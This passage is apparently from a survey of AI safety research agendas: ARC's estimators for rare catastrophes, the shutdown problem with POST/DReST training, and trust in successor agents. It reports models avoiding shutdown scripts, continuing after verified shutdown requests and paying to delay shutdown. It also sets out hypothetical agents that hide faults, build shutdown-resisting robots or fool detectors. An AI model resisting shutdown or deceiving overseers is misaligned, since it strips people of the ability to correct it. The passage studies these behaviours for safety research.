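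*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) proves that this works for networks with random weights. To reach an average squared error of ε² in a network of width *n*, sampling needs time proportional to n²/ε², because it takes about 1/ε² runs and each involves n² multiplications per layer. The paper's best algorithm needs time proportional to n/ε². The proof assumes a fixed number of layers, a polynomial in place of ReLU, and a target error small enough for the network's width.

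Their experiments used ReLU. To find the true averages, they ran each network on about 17 billion random inputs, far more than any of the methods could afford. They then compared squared errors at the same number of arithmetic operations, on networks of width 256:

| Hidden layers | Result of the best algorithms against sampling |
|---|---|
| 2 | Error about 1,000 times smaller |
| 4 | Error about 10 to 100 times smaller |
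| 8 | Worse than sampling once *K* reaches 4 |

In the four-layer case, an estimate that takes as many operations as 10,000 samples is about as accurate as one from 100,000 to a million samples. These figures don't measure running time. In the current code, steps that account for few of the operations take up most of the running time, but Wu and colleagues expect better programming to fix this.

The advantage was larger for rare events. The team replaced the last ReLU with a test that returns 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability of passing the test. Using about as much computation as it takes to draw 5,695 samples, their algorithm estimated probabilities near one in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%. A set of 5,695 samples would have a 99% chance of containing no such event.

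Besides providing a guarantee, theory helped Wu and colleagues improve cumulant propagation. The straightforward version ignores some terms that stay large however wide the network is, and they found two corrections by analysing the error mathematically. Without these corrections, the error stopped shrinking as the networks grew wider. Experimenters who had tried only the straightforward version might have concluded that the whole approach fails.

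The results don't yet extend to trained networks. As a first test, Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the estimates are reliable only for random weights and training makes the weights less random. In 2025, the centre reported substantial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer and a trained final layer, but not a full solution.

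### From training to the probability of catastrophe

The centre wants to use such estimators to prevent disasters that no test would reveal. While a company trains a model, a program would detect new structure in the weights and record it as advice for the estimator. The estimator would use this advice and a description of the inputs the model will receive to calculate the probability that the model does something catastrophic. The company would then adjust the weights to lower the estimate, and repeat the process until the probability was acceptably low.

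Ordinary training cannot discourage a failure so rare that it never comes up during training. If a disaster happens on one input in a billion, a million random examples have only a 0.1% chance of including it. An estimator could give a useful estimate of its probability before it had ever happened.

The inputs have to come from the real world, because nobody can deduce how often people ask a chatbot for help with homework. The centre is willing to estimate such facts from samples because, unless someone has deliberately poisoned the data, it wasn't designed to mislead the people studying it. But training rewards a model for looking good to its makers, so the centre would study the data statistically and the model mechanistically.

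The plan is attractive because it could detect a model that behaves well only while it is being tested, which more tests might never do. But it requires a lot of cooperation from the companies that train the models. The advice comes from watching the training, so an outside group with only the finished weights could not carry out the plan. Companies would have to build the monitoring into their most expensive training runs, which might double the cost of those runs.

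### What the centre has not solved

The most serious gap is between random networks and trained ones, which need advice. According to the Alignment Research Center, its team doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial case of turning structure into advice, and continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag". Its best guess is that advice should be a kind of compression. For example, a short program containing the rules of some board games, a learning algorithm and a random seed could in principle recreate AlphaZero, a game-playing network that learned entirely by playing against itself. That program would take very long to run, so the advice might also include longer programs that recreate the network faster. This suggests a form the answer might take, but no one has turned it into a method.

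Cryptography gives a reason to think that studying finished weights could never be enough. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so that no efficient method can learn anything from its code except what the program outputs for each input. If a model's weights were scrambled in this way, we could learn no more by inspecting them than by testing the model. The centre proposes to record structure while training creates it. This seems sensible, but no one has yet shown that a monitor could recognise the important structure in time.

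Another hope is *mechanistic anomaly detection*, which would reveal when a model gets a good result for the wrong reason. For example, a security system might show that a building is safe because no one has broken in, or because someone has hacked the cameras. The idea is easy to understand, but nobody has stated it as a precise mathematical conjecture, let alone found strong evidence for it. The centre treats it as optional and has mostly set it aside.

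The estimator also needs a mathematical definition of what it is estimating. For catastrophes, the centre's provisional answer is a detector built from other AI systems, but a model smarter than the detector could find ways to fool it. One possible remedy is to add every fact the model learns in training to the advice, so that the overseer has all the information the model has. For good behaviour more generally, one option in the staff account is an AI that helps its user stay safe and leaves hard questions to the user's future judgement. Such an AI must improve the user's life without manipulating the user into approving of it, and the difference is hard to define. According to the account, this is the most neglected part of the agenda, and nobody is likely to be able to test solutions for years.

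### Where people and compute would help

Logical uncertainty does very well on precision. The task "Find an estimator that beats sampling on random networks of this type" is clear, and anyone can check an answer by comparing it with a long sampling run. The work also divides easily, because different groups can take different architectures. The Alignment Research Center suggests that one academic could extend its results to transformers, the architecture behind language models, while another works on Turing machines. Its *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* opens part of the work to the public, with at least $100,000 in prizes for better estimates of random multilayer perceptrons. Such tasks suit AI agents because humans have already chosen how to score the answers.

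Extra money is worth less for this part of the work, though, because newcomers will probably work on it anyway and AI systems may soon solve many of the problems cheaply. Funders should also be careful about treating success on random networks as progress towards safe frontier models. AIcrowd, the company that runs the contest with the centre, says that methods for trained networks are the ultimate goal and are "remarkably hard" to produce.

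The full plan requires estimators for many architectures, a way to turn structure into advice, a way to handle real data, and a definition of what to avoid. Suppose, with invented numbers, that these have an 80%, 20%, 60% and 40% chance of being ready in time, and that the chances are independent. The chance that all four will be ready is then 3.8%. New work that raises the chance for estimators from 80% to 90% would raise the total to 4.3%, while work that raises the chance for advice from 20% to 30% would raise it to 5.8%, a gain four times as large.

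Compute should therefore go to estimators for new architectures, where sampling provides an independent check. The few people who are good at finding definitions should work on advice, starting with the smallest trained network whose behaviour is badly mispredicted by an estimator designed for random networks. They would need to identify the structure that causes the error, describe it in a form the estimator can use, and show that the corrected estimate beats sampling on networks they had not studied.

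## Shutdown and incomplete preferences

The shutdown problem also has exact statements and proofs, and since 2024 researchers have tested one proposed solution by training small AI systems. This solution gives an agent deliberately incomplete preferences, so that it doesn't care how long it runs. If this works in powerful systems, people could switch off an agent even if they had failed to give it the right goals.

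### What a corrigible agent must do

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) sets four requirements for a corrigible agent. It must tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive them. It should repair safety measures such as a shutdown button if they break, or at least report the damage. It must also preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, even when it modifies itself or builds other agents.

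Soares and colleagues wanted an agent with no incentive to deceive people or block the shutdown button, so they rejected the simple approach of adding penalties for those behaviors. An agent that still had a reason to deceive people would search for ways to mislead them that the penalty didn't cover. The researchers compared this approach to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element.

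In a simple model of the shutdown problem, the agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. If they don't press it, the agent receives the ordinary utility of its work. If they do, it receives a fixed utility for shutting down, and the difficulty is in choosing that value.

Suppose that a factory robot's work is worth 10 if nobody presses the button, and that there is a 50% chance somebody will. By giving up 1 unit of work, the robot can either hide a fault, which cuts the chance to 10%, or fake one, which raises it to 90%. Its expected utilities are then:

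| Payoff for shutting down | Work normally | Hide a fault | Fake a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

Soares and colleagues proved that this happens in general. If the payoff is too low, the agent will accept a loss to stop people from pressing the button. If it is too high, the agent will accept a loss to make them press it, perhaps by behaving badly on purpose. A payoff of 10 works here because it equals the value of carrying on, but the right number changes whenever the robot's prospects change.

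Utility indifference automatically gives an agent that shuts down a compensating reward equal to what it would have expected from continuing. According to *Utility indifference*, an entry on the alignment website Arbital, the aim is an agent that neither prevents nor causes the pressing of its shutdown button, and that wants to keep the button working even if it can rewrite itself.

The compensation fails to achieve the last part. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) explains that the compensation makes the agent act as if shutdown were impossible, so the agent has no reason to preserve its ability to shut down safely. Suppose the wire from the button breaks, and repairing it would lower the robot's expected utility from 10 to 9.9, whether or not anyone presses the button. The robot will leave the wire broken. It also plans badly. Given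 a choice between a quick job worth 10 and a year-long project worth 30, it will start the project even if its owners are almost certain to turn it off before it can finish.

### Why ordinary preferences lead to resistance

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proved more general theorems that also cover agents that don't maximise expected utility. The theorems concern an agent that can leave the shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. Its choice affects only the probability of a press. Under six conditions, the agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers the outcome in which nobody presses the button, and will try to cause one if it has the opposite preference.

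The argument assumes that the agent predicts what it would do after each outcome and doesn't care about tampering with the button for its own sake. Leaving the button alone and preventing a press then differ only in how likely each outcome is, say a 50% or a 90% chance of staying on. The agent prefers a higher chance of its preferred outcome, here staying on, so it prevents the press. The argument also assumes that the agent's preferences are transitive and don't depend on which other options are available, and that it doesn't mind shifts of probability between outcomes it considers equally good.

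An agent with no preference about the button would be safe, but Thornley also proved that agents discriminating enough to be useful will often have such a preference. This theorem assumes complete preferences, which means that an agent that prefers neither of two outcomes must rate them as exactly equal, so it will prefer either one if that one is improved at all. If a delivery robot is indifferent between stopping now and making ten more deliveries, it will prefer making eleven to stopping. Another of Thornley's theorems shows that a more patient agent will give up more now to influence the button later, which is a problem because useful agents need patience.

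### How incomplete preferences could help

Thornley proposes giving up completeness. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X over Y, and it lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. A holidaymaker might choose at random between the mountains and a seaside hotel, and still do so when the hotel adds a free breakfast. But they would always choose the hotel with breakfast over the same hotel without it. No utility function can represent these preferences, because the mountains would need the same utility as both versions of the hotel.

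A *trajectory* is one possible life of the agent, and its length is the time until shutdown. Thornley wants agents to satisfy *Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories* (POST). Such an agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length, and none between trajectories of different lengths. For example, it might always choose a one-day trajectory in which it makes $5 over a one-day trajectory in which it makes $4, but choose at random between the $4 trajectory and a two-day trajectory in which it makes $1 million.

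This agent need not decide at random whether to resist shutdown, because a competent agent is never completely certain how long it will run. It might have a 1% chance of stopping early if it resists and a 99% chance if it doesn't. These options are lotteries over the same possible lengths, and POST allows the agent to have preferences between them. Thornley proves that an agent that satisfies POST and three more conditions has preferences only between lotteries of this kind.

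The next step relies on a condition that Thornley expects competent agents to meet anyway. An agent that lacks a preference between several outcomes won't give anything up to make one of them more likely. For example, someone who is happy to let a spinning wheel choose their ice cream won't bribe the seller to bias the wheel. Since a POST agent lacks a preference between different lengths, it won't give anything up to shift probability from one length to another. Thornley calls this *Neutrality*. More exactly, if two lotteries cover the same lengths, and one is at least as good given every length and better given some length, the agent always chooses that one, whatever the probabilities of the lengths.

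*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on choices like this. In one, a model must summarise a legal case for a score out of ten. It can leave its shutdown time to chance, or spend time on a script that will probably keep it running longer but makes the summary worse.

| Choice | If shutdown comes early | If shutdown comes late | Expected score |
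|---|---|---|---|
| Leave shutdown alone | Score 3 (65% chance) | Score 9 (35% chance) | 5.10 |
| Write the script | Score 1 (25% chance) | Score 7 (75% chance) | 5.50 |

An agent that maximises its expected score writes the script, because doing so gives an expected score of 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 7 = 5.50. A neutral agent compares 3 with 1 and 9 with 7, and declines because writing the script gives the lower score in both cases.

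### Where a neutral agent could still go wrong

Neutrality prevents resistance only when resisting uses resources the agent could have put toward its goal. Thornley thinks this is almost always true, since resistance takes time, energy or computing power. One exception is accidental resistance. An agent that wants paperclips might build its factory on top of the off switch because that is the most convenient site. Several independent off switches would make such an accident unlikely to prevent shutdown.

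A commitment made in advance is harder to deal with. Suppose an agent will earn $1 on each of its first two days, and a coin toss decides whether it would earn $3 or nothing on a third. If the third day is worthless, people will leave the agent running. If it is valuable, they will shut the agent down first with 80% probability. Before the toss, the agent can build a robot that resists shutdown only if the third day is valuable, which cuts the probability of shutdown in that case to 20%. If shutdown comes before the third day, the agent earns $2 with or without the robot. But if it reaches the third day, its average total is $3.33 with the robot and $2.50 without. A neutral agent therefore builds the robot if doing so costs nothing. Thornley replies that such commitments will normally cost something, and that a neutral agent will choose the cheapest way to make them, which is likely to be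 a way people notice.

Neutrality alone also doesn't make an agent useful. Suppose it can earn $1 today, or nothing today and $3 tomorrow if it is still running. The first option is better if the agent runs for one day and the second is better if it runs for two, so Neutrality doesn't determine which it picks. Thornley derives a stronger condition, *Neutrality+*, under which the agent adds up the utilities it would get at each possible lifespan and ignores how its actions affect the chances of each. Earning now gives 1 for either lifespan, a total of 2. Waiting gives 0 for one day and 3 for two, a total of 3, so the agent waits. It behaves roughly as you might if you were certain you couldn't affect when you died.

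An agent that is neutral about when it is shut down might also be reckless. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn $1 honestly or steal $2. It will earn another $100 if it isn't shut down first, but stealing raises the chance of shutdown from 1% to 99%. Honest work brings in $100 on average and theft only $3. The neutral agent still steals, because theft leaves it $1 richer whether shutdown comes early or late. Thornley replies that its owners can shut it down and retrain it not to steal. This is a good answer for mistakes that people can undo, but an agent that did irreversible damage would not be safe even if it then accepted shutdown.

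### Whether the agent would complete its preferences

Incomplete preferences can seem to make an agent easy to exploit. Suppose an agent holds a ticket to a long life with ten coins. It has no preference between this and a short life with five coins, so it may agree to swap. It may then swap the short life for a long one with nine coins, losing a coin for nothing. Philosophers call such a series of trades a *money pump*. A capable agent might see this danger and complete its preferences to protect itself, after which it might resist shutdown.

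Thornley answers that the agent can instead make a plan and stick to it. For example, it could refuse any option that is worse than one it has already given up. He cites, among other work, Sami Petersen's "Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences" and his own earlier reply, both from 2023. Some philosophers consider this kind of planning irrational because it makes an agent's choices depend on what happened in the past. But designers only need an agent that can follow such a plan, and such an agent is clearly possible. Neutrality+ also gives the agent complete preferences over the lotteries it will face in use, so this trap should rarely arise.

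A more troubling money pump arises because neutral agents violate independence, von Neumann and Morgenstern's condition about mixing lotteries. Thornley accepts that an agent might change its preferences to avoid the resulting losses, and might then resist shutdown. He expects such a change to be difficult, resource-intensive and easy to notice. The experiments so far are too short and simple to show whether he is right.

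### Training an agent not to care

To train agents to satisfy POST, Thornley and colleagues use *Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories* (DReST). The agent plays many rounds of the same game without remembering earlier rounds. It earns less for a length it has already chosen often. For collecting a coin of value *c* in round *i*, it receives

λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1, *n* is the number of earlier rounds that had the length the agent has now chosen, *k* is the number of available lengths, and *m* is the most the agent could collect in a life of the chosen length.

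Suppose there are two lengths, λ is 0.9, and the agent always collects everything it can, so that its values of *c*/*m* add up to 1 in each round. If it chooses the long life twice in a row, its reward in the second round is 0.9^(1 − 1/2), or 0.95. Over four rounds it receives:

| Policy | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose the long life | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 3.70 |
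| Alternate between long and short | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 4.11 |
| Toss a coin every round (average) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.01 |

Alternating would be best, but an agent without memory can't do it, so it should toss a coin. Over the 64 rounds in the original experiment, tossing a coin would earn about 67 on average, while always choosing the long life would earn about 19. Thornley and colleagues prove that any policy with the highest expected reward chooses evenly between lengths and does as well as possible within each length.

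They measure these two properties separately. NEUTRALITY is the entropy of the agent's choice of length, a standard measure of randomness. With two possible lengths, it is 0 if the agent always chooses the same one and 1 if it chooses each half the time. USEFULNESS is the average share of the available reward that the agent collects, given the length it chose.

The first agents collected coins on a small grid, where they could press a button to delay shutdown. Agents trained with DReST scored 0.99 for NEUTRALITY, compared with 0.20 for agents trained in the ordinary way. The DReST agents' USEFULNESS was slightly lower, at 0.90 compared with 0.94.

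Cullen and colleagues then trained neural networks with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them on grids they had not seen. NEUTRALITY was about 0.75 with PPO and 0.77 with A2C, against 0 for ordinary agents. An agent that chooses between two lengths with a 79/21 split scores about 0.75, so these agents still noticeably favored some lengths over others. Surprisingly, they were 11% (PPO) and 17% (A2C) more USEFUL than ordinary agents on the new grids. Cullen and colleagues suggest that random choices keep the networks from fitting the training grids too closely.

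### Results for language models

Cullen and colleagues first published their work in April 2026, but replaced the language-model results in October after finding that the order of the answer options partly explained some of them. For example, a model that always picks option (a) will seem to choose the length of its life at random if the long life is sometimes (a) and sometimes (b). For the new experiments, they used bigger models, randomised the order and had the models reason before answering. Most of the randomness in the new results remains when the order is fixed.

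Four open models were trained on 2,048 questions, each asking the model to choose when it would shut down and how good its work would be. On new kinds of tasks, NEUTRALITY rose to between 0.65 and 0.88, compared with at most 0.06 after ordinary fine-tuning, and USEFULNESS stayed at 0.99 or above.

The more important test was whether the models would pay to influence their shutdown, as in the legal-summary example. They had never trained on such questions, since every choice in training had a certain outcome. The table gives the percentage of answers in which each model paid. In the second test, paying raised the expected score by only 0.25 to 0.6 points.

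| Model | Main test: ordinary training | Main test: DReST | Small-gain test: ordinary training | Small-gain test: DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.0 | 67.7 | 70.9 | 44.6 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4 | 93.4 | 90.7 | 73.4 |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1 | 66.2 | 75.7 | 48.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4 | 75.4 | 92.9 | 71.2 |

DReST lowered the rate by 5 to 20 percentage points in the main test and by 17 to 27 in the other. A neutral agent would never pay, but in the main test every model still paid in about two-thirds or more of its answers. The model with the highest NEUTRALITY, gpt-oss-20b, paid three-quarters of the time. These models apparently don't yet meet the other conditions in Thornley's proof, which he expects competent agents to satisfy without special training. More capable models might meet them, but researchers need to test whether they do.

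Cullen and colleagues give good evidence that training did not just make the models more random about everything, which would also reduce the rates without making the models neutral. General randomness would push a rate towards 50%, but two of the models fell below 50% in the small-gain test. The trained models also still made sensible choices elsewhere. They influenced shutdown in only 3% to 8% of answers when doing so lowered both the expected score and the score for each length.

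### Whether the problem is real and the cost worth paying

Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the theorems don't show that shutting down a dangerous AI would be difficult. He points out that Thornley's theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to shut down. Thorstad's dog prefers eating something disgusting to leaving it alone, but drops it when told to. An agent might likewise prefer to keep running until someone asks it to stop, because the request is evidence that continuing could lead to disaster. An agent that respects people's wishes will also violate one of Thornley's six conditions, because it will care whether it tampers with the button after a request.

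Thorstad makes a similar objection to a theorem by Krakovna and Kramar, in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). They assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any goal that fits its training. So for each goal that favours shutdown in a new situation, there is an equally likely one, with two rewards swapped, that favours staying on. Thorstad replies that training carries over to new situations better than this assumption implies. For example, an AI that has learned not to steal garden snakes probably won't steal an albino one.

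Thorstad is right that both arguments need further assumptions about what agents will want. But Thornley proposes POST as a safeguard in case other attempts to align an agent have failed, when nobody can count on the agent to respect people's wishes. The disagreement is mostly about how likely those attempts are to fail.

Experiments with current models support both sides. In a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues that Thorstad discusses, three leading models avoided a shutdown script in 88% to 95% of trials, but clear instructions to allow shutdown nearly eliminated this in two of them. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted shutdown requests into recordings of real tasks and gave models a way to verify who had sent them. Across 63,000 tests, the seven models failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the type of task. The worst result was 11.7%, for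 Qwen 3.8 27B on one set of tasks. Some models verified a request and carried on anyway, often to finish their work. This shows that a clear request from the right person isn't always enough, though it is far from a determined effort to survive.

Thorstad also thinks neutrality sacrifices too much value. He compares a neutral agent to someone who decides not to pay their taxes because, whether or not they go to jail for evasion, they will be richer if they haven't paid. This reasoning ignores that paying makes jail less likely. In his example, an agent has two moves, or five if it presses a button. Suppose it can collect one coin in two moves and two coins in five. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects both, while a neutral agent chooses at random and averages 1.5. If five moves were enough to collect 100 coins, the neutral agent would still choose at random and average only 50.5.

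Thornley had already answered this kind of comparison in 2025. The tax evader makes a mistake because they would rather pay and stay free than keep the money and go to jail. A POST agent has no preference between a long life with many coins and a short life with few, so it isn't acting against its own preferences. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that USEFULNESS differs from ordinary usefulness and plan to test how well neutral agents perform when the length of their lives counts too.

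This answer defends the agent's rationality, but its owner may still lose money. In Thorstad's example, the owner can avoid most of the loss by deciding how long the agent should run. Recklessness, like that of the agent that gives up $100 for an extra dollar, is harder to avoid. Each time a company found a new kind of reckless behaviour, it would have to retrain its agent, and it might decide the protection wasn't worth the trouble.

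### Other formal approaches

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) treats shutdown as a game between a robot and the person it assists. The robot's goal is to satisfy the person's preferences, which it has to learn from their choices. If the person is fully rational, the robot always stays under their supervision. If the person makes mistakes, the robot stays under their supervision only if it also tracks its uncertainty about what they want.

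In this account, the incomplete preferences are the human's. Someone who has to choose between two answers they can't compare may choose differently on different days, and a robot that assumes complete preferences will mistake this for irrationality. For shutdown, Benavoli and colleagues put obedience above every other aim, so no amount of success at a task can make up for evading shutdown. They note that this priority is hard to teach from examples of human preferences. A strict priority could also make an agent useless if its options always differed slightly in the chance of disobedience, since that difference would decide every choice.

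In *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), Goldstein and Robinson propose an agent whose goal is to be shut down and that does useful work to earn it. Such an agent has an incentive to manipulate people into turning it off, though Goldstein and Robinson consider this problem manageable. Rubi Hudson has proposed training an agent to act as if it could refuse shutdown requests without giving anything up, but to accept any it receives. One advantage this method shares with POST is that researchers can test it on today's systems.

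### What to fund next

The shutdown problem does well on most of the criteria. People need an answer before hand-over, since a corrigible AI could take on many of the other problems. POST and Neutrality are precise enough to write in Lean, few people work on them, and DReST applies to the networks that companies train. DReST also seems to require little extra training, because the experiments on language models used the same questions and the same number of answers as ordinary fine-tuning. The main doubts are whether the method works in much stronger systems and whether companies would accept reckless agents.

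Compute can help answer the first question. The largest language model tested so far had about 20 billion parameters, and it only stated its choices in short written answers. Researchers should train larger models on tasks that take hours, then interrupt the models mid-task. Much of this work could start now, because Biyani and colleagues have released code that turns any recorded task into a shutdown test. Their results also suggest including fake requests, since Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32 shutdown requests that the researchers had hidden in files and data when it had no way to verify the sender.

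The most useful comparison would be between DReST and training a model directly not to resist shutdown. Thornley expects POST to carry over better to new situations because it is simple and because trainers can easily observe how long an agent runs. If direct training works just as well, companies can avoid the drawbacks of neutrality. AI agents could also search for more cases like the robot that resists only on valuable days, since each one would reveal a gap in the theory before it showed up in a real system.

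The few people who are good at definitions should work on the problems Neutrality doesn't solve. Neutrality doesn't by itself stop an agent from building successors that resist shutdown, and it allows an agent to delay shutdown when the same action helps with its task. In a control test, models trained with DReST took such actions in 95% to 100% of their answers, as a neutral agent should. An assistant that flatters its users to earn better ratings may also persuade them to keep it running, and Neutrality gives it no reason to stop flattering them. Soares and colleagues' ban on manipulation would rule this out, but trainers can't enforce it until someone defines the line between helpful persuasion and manipulation.

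## Trust in successor systems

An agent that accepts shutdown may still build another agent that doesn't. A design that tiles would rule this out, which is useful even if nobody plans to let an AI rewrite itself. Abram Demski argues in *seeking collaborators* that people whose AI would remove its safeguards if it could are in effect fighting it, and must never give it the chance.

### Approving decisions nobody can foresee

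Yudkowsky's *Vingean reflection* uses the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers could not predict its moves, but they knew how it searched through possible continuations. They therefore had good reason to believe that it was trying to win and would do so effectively. An agent that builds a smarter successor needs a similarly abstract belief about what the successor will try to do and how effectively it will do it.

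The usual model of expected utility cannot represent such a belief, because it assumes the agent works out everything that follows from each choice, including all that its successor would do. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares therefore studied agents that use formal proofs to reason about their successors, according to MIRI's *New report* (2015). They called reliable reasoning about a smarter successor *Vingean reflection*, after the novelist Vernor Vinge.

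In the simplest version, agent A acts only when it can prove that the action is safe, and it wants to build agent B, which will follow the same rule. A cannot list B's future actions, but it can reason that B will act only on proofs of safety and that whatever B proves is true, so everything B does will be safe. A can confirm by reading B's code that B will act only on such proofs, but the difficulty is in establishing that whatever B proves is true.

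### Löb's theorem and a chain of three

In 1955 Martin Löb proved that if a consistent formal system T includes Peano Arithmetic (PA) and can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true", then T can prove φ. The result follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

1. Suppose T proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true".
2. Suppose also that T does not prove φ. Adding "φ is false" to T then gives a consistent system, T*. (If T* contained a contradiction, T could prove φ by contradiction.)
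3. T* proves that φ is false. By step 1, it therefore proves that T does not prove φ.
4. T* can also carry out the reasoning in step 2, so it proves that T* is consistent.
5. Gödel's theorem rules this out for a consistent system, so the supposition in step 2 must be wrong, and T proves φ.

Now let φ be "cutting the brake cable is safe". If A can prove that its own system's proofs of safety are always right, it can also prove that cutting the brake cable is safe. The same goes for every other action, so A will do anything. To avoid this, A can approve B only if B reasons in a weaker system. A chain of three looks like this:

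| Agent | What it assumes | Whom it can approve |
|---|---|---|
| A | Everything B assumes, and that whatever B's system proves is true | B |
| B | PA, and that whatever PA proves is true | C |
| C | PA | Only agents that use a system weaker than PA |

A longer chain of successors needs a stronger system at the start, but each generation loses some of its maker's ability to reason, which is the opposite of self-improvement. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this the Löbian obstacle in a 2013 draft, "Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI". They found technical ways to avoid it for agents that act on proofs, but left open how an agent that weighs probabilities should judge its successor.

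Agents that use the same system can sometimes trust each other, but for fragile reasons. In *a simple model of the loebstacle*, each agent in an endless chain can continue, quit or explode. The first earns 1 by continuing, the next ½, the next ¼ and so on, so the chain earns 2 if nobody stops. Quitting ends the game and earns nothing more, while exploding loses 10. Each agent goes through its options in a fixed order and takes the first one it can prove will earn a certain amount.

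If the second agent starts by trying to prove in PA that exploding would earn more than −10, it will explode only if PA proves a falsehood, because exploding doesn't earn more than −10. But the first agent cannot prove in PA that PA is consistent, so it cannot rule out an explosion, and it quits with 0. If every agent instead starts by trying to prove that continuing would earn a suitably modest amount, Löb's theorem lets them all prove that the chain will continue. Trust therefore depends on the order in which a successor happens to consider its options.

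### Ways around the obstacle

One way to keep the proofs is to make stronger assumptions. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, added the principle "if this is provable, then it is true" to the proof checker HOL4. To justify this principle, they assumed that a *large cardinal* exists, an infinity so big that the standard axioms of mathematics cannot prove its existence. The agent must then accept without proof an axiom stronger than anything it is trying to justify.

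Another way is to let the successor think but not act. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests that the first agent use the successor as a theorem-proving assistant and consider its conclusions one at a time. Mathematicians now use AI with Lean similarly. This arrangement avoids the problem posed by Löb's theorem, but it gives up most of what people want from a more capable agent.

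Another option is to change the logic. Three standard conditions together imply Löb's theorem: the agent knows whatever it can prove, knows what follows from things it knows, and knows that it knows them. Any logic that escapes the theorem must therefore weaken at least one of these conditions. According to *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024), most models of agency in game theory, computer science and philosophy use logics that become inconsistent once agents can form sentences about themselves. The paper offers two alternatives.

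Most later work replaces proof with probability. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced a "loophole" in Alfred Tarski's theorem that no sufficiently expressive formal language can define truth for its own sentences. Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász had found that a reasoner can hold beliefs about its own probabilities that are accurate to within any margin of error above zero.

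For example, let G be the sentence "my probability for G is below ½". If the reasoner gave G a probability of 0.4, it would be certain that this was below ½, and so certain of G. If it gave G 0.6, it would be certain that G was false. It can only give G exactly ½. It is then certain that its probability lies between 0.499 and 0.501, or within any narrower range around ½, but not whether it is below ½. This tiny uncertainty prevents the contradiction. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* acknowledges that its proof shows such probabilities exist without giving a way to compute them.

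Logical inductors are computable in principle, and they trust their own later beliefs. If an inductor supposes that it will assign a statement a probability above 80% after more computation, then on that supposition it already assigns the statement at least 80%, apart from errors that vanish in the long run. But an agent could trust a successor's beliefs in this way and still doubt its goals.

Heuristic estimators might trust themselves too. Christiano and colleagues point out that an estimator could change an estimate based on evidence that a good argument exists, before anyone finds the argument, and that Löb's theorem doesn't seem to prevent this. Nobody can test the idea properly without a working estimator.

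### Demski's theorems about trust

Demski has "lost interest" in the Löbian approach because he thinks probabilistic results can be strong enough and rely on less suspicious tricks. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) defines one agent as trusting another if it doesn't prefer to make any of a given set of possible modifications to the other. This definition covers an AI's trust in its successor and a person's trust in an AI. It also covers corrigibility, since an AI that trusts people in this sense doesn't want to interfere with their decision to correct it.

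Their agents follow *updateless decision theory*, which means they take the action they would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation they were in. Most agents sometimes wish they had committed to an action in advance, for example to make a costly threat believable, and so have a reason to rewrite themselves. An updateless agent doesn't need to rewrite itself for this purpose, because it would carry out the threat anyway.

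The simplest theorem is about an agent that chooses its responses to every possible situation at once. The theorem assumes that reward depends only on outward behaviour. For any plan that involves self-modification, another plan then produces the same behaviour without it and gets the same reward, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because an agent that has already settled every future choice doesn't need to trust a successor to choose well.

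A more realistic agent makes one choice at a time, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must choose between a green and a red button twice, and the second time it can't remember which it pressed first. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that it pressed red the first time, it should press red the second time. Such an agent would do better to rewrite itself so that it always presses green.

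Demski and colleagues' best theorem rules out such failures by assumption, but otherwise lets the agent reason about its future choices without knowing what they will be. The agent knows only that it will pick whatever looks best at the time. Suppose it will choose between A and B tomorrow, expects 7 from A and 6 from B, and could rewrite itself today to guarantee A. If it worries about making a mistake and so values tomorrow's choice at 6.5, it will rewrite itself. The theorem requires it to value that choice at 7 or more. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and admit that the requirement comes close to assuming the foresight they wanted to avoid.

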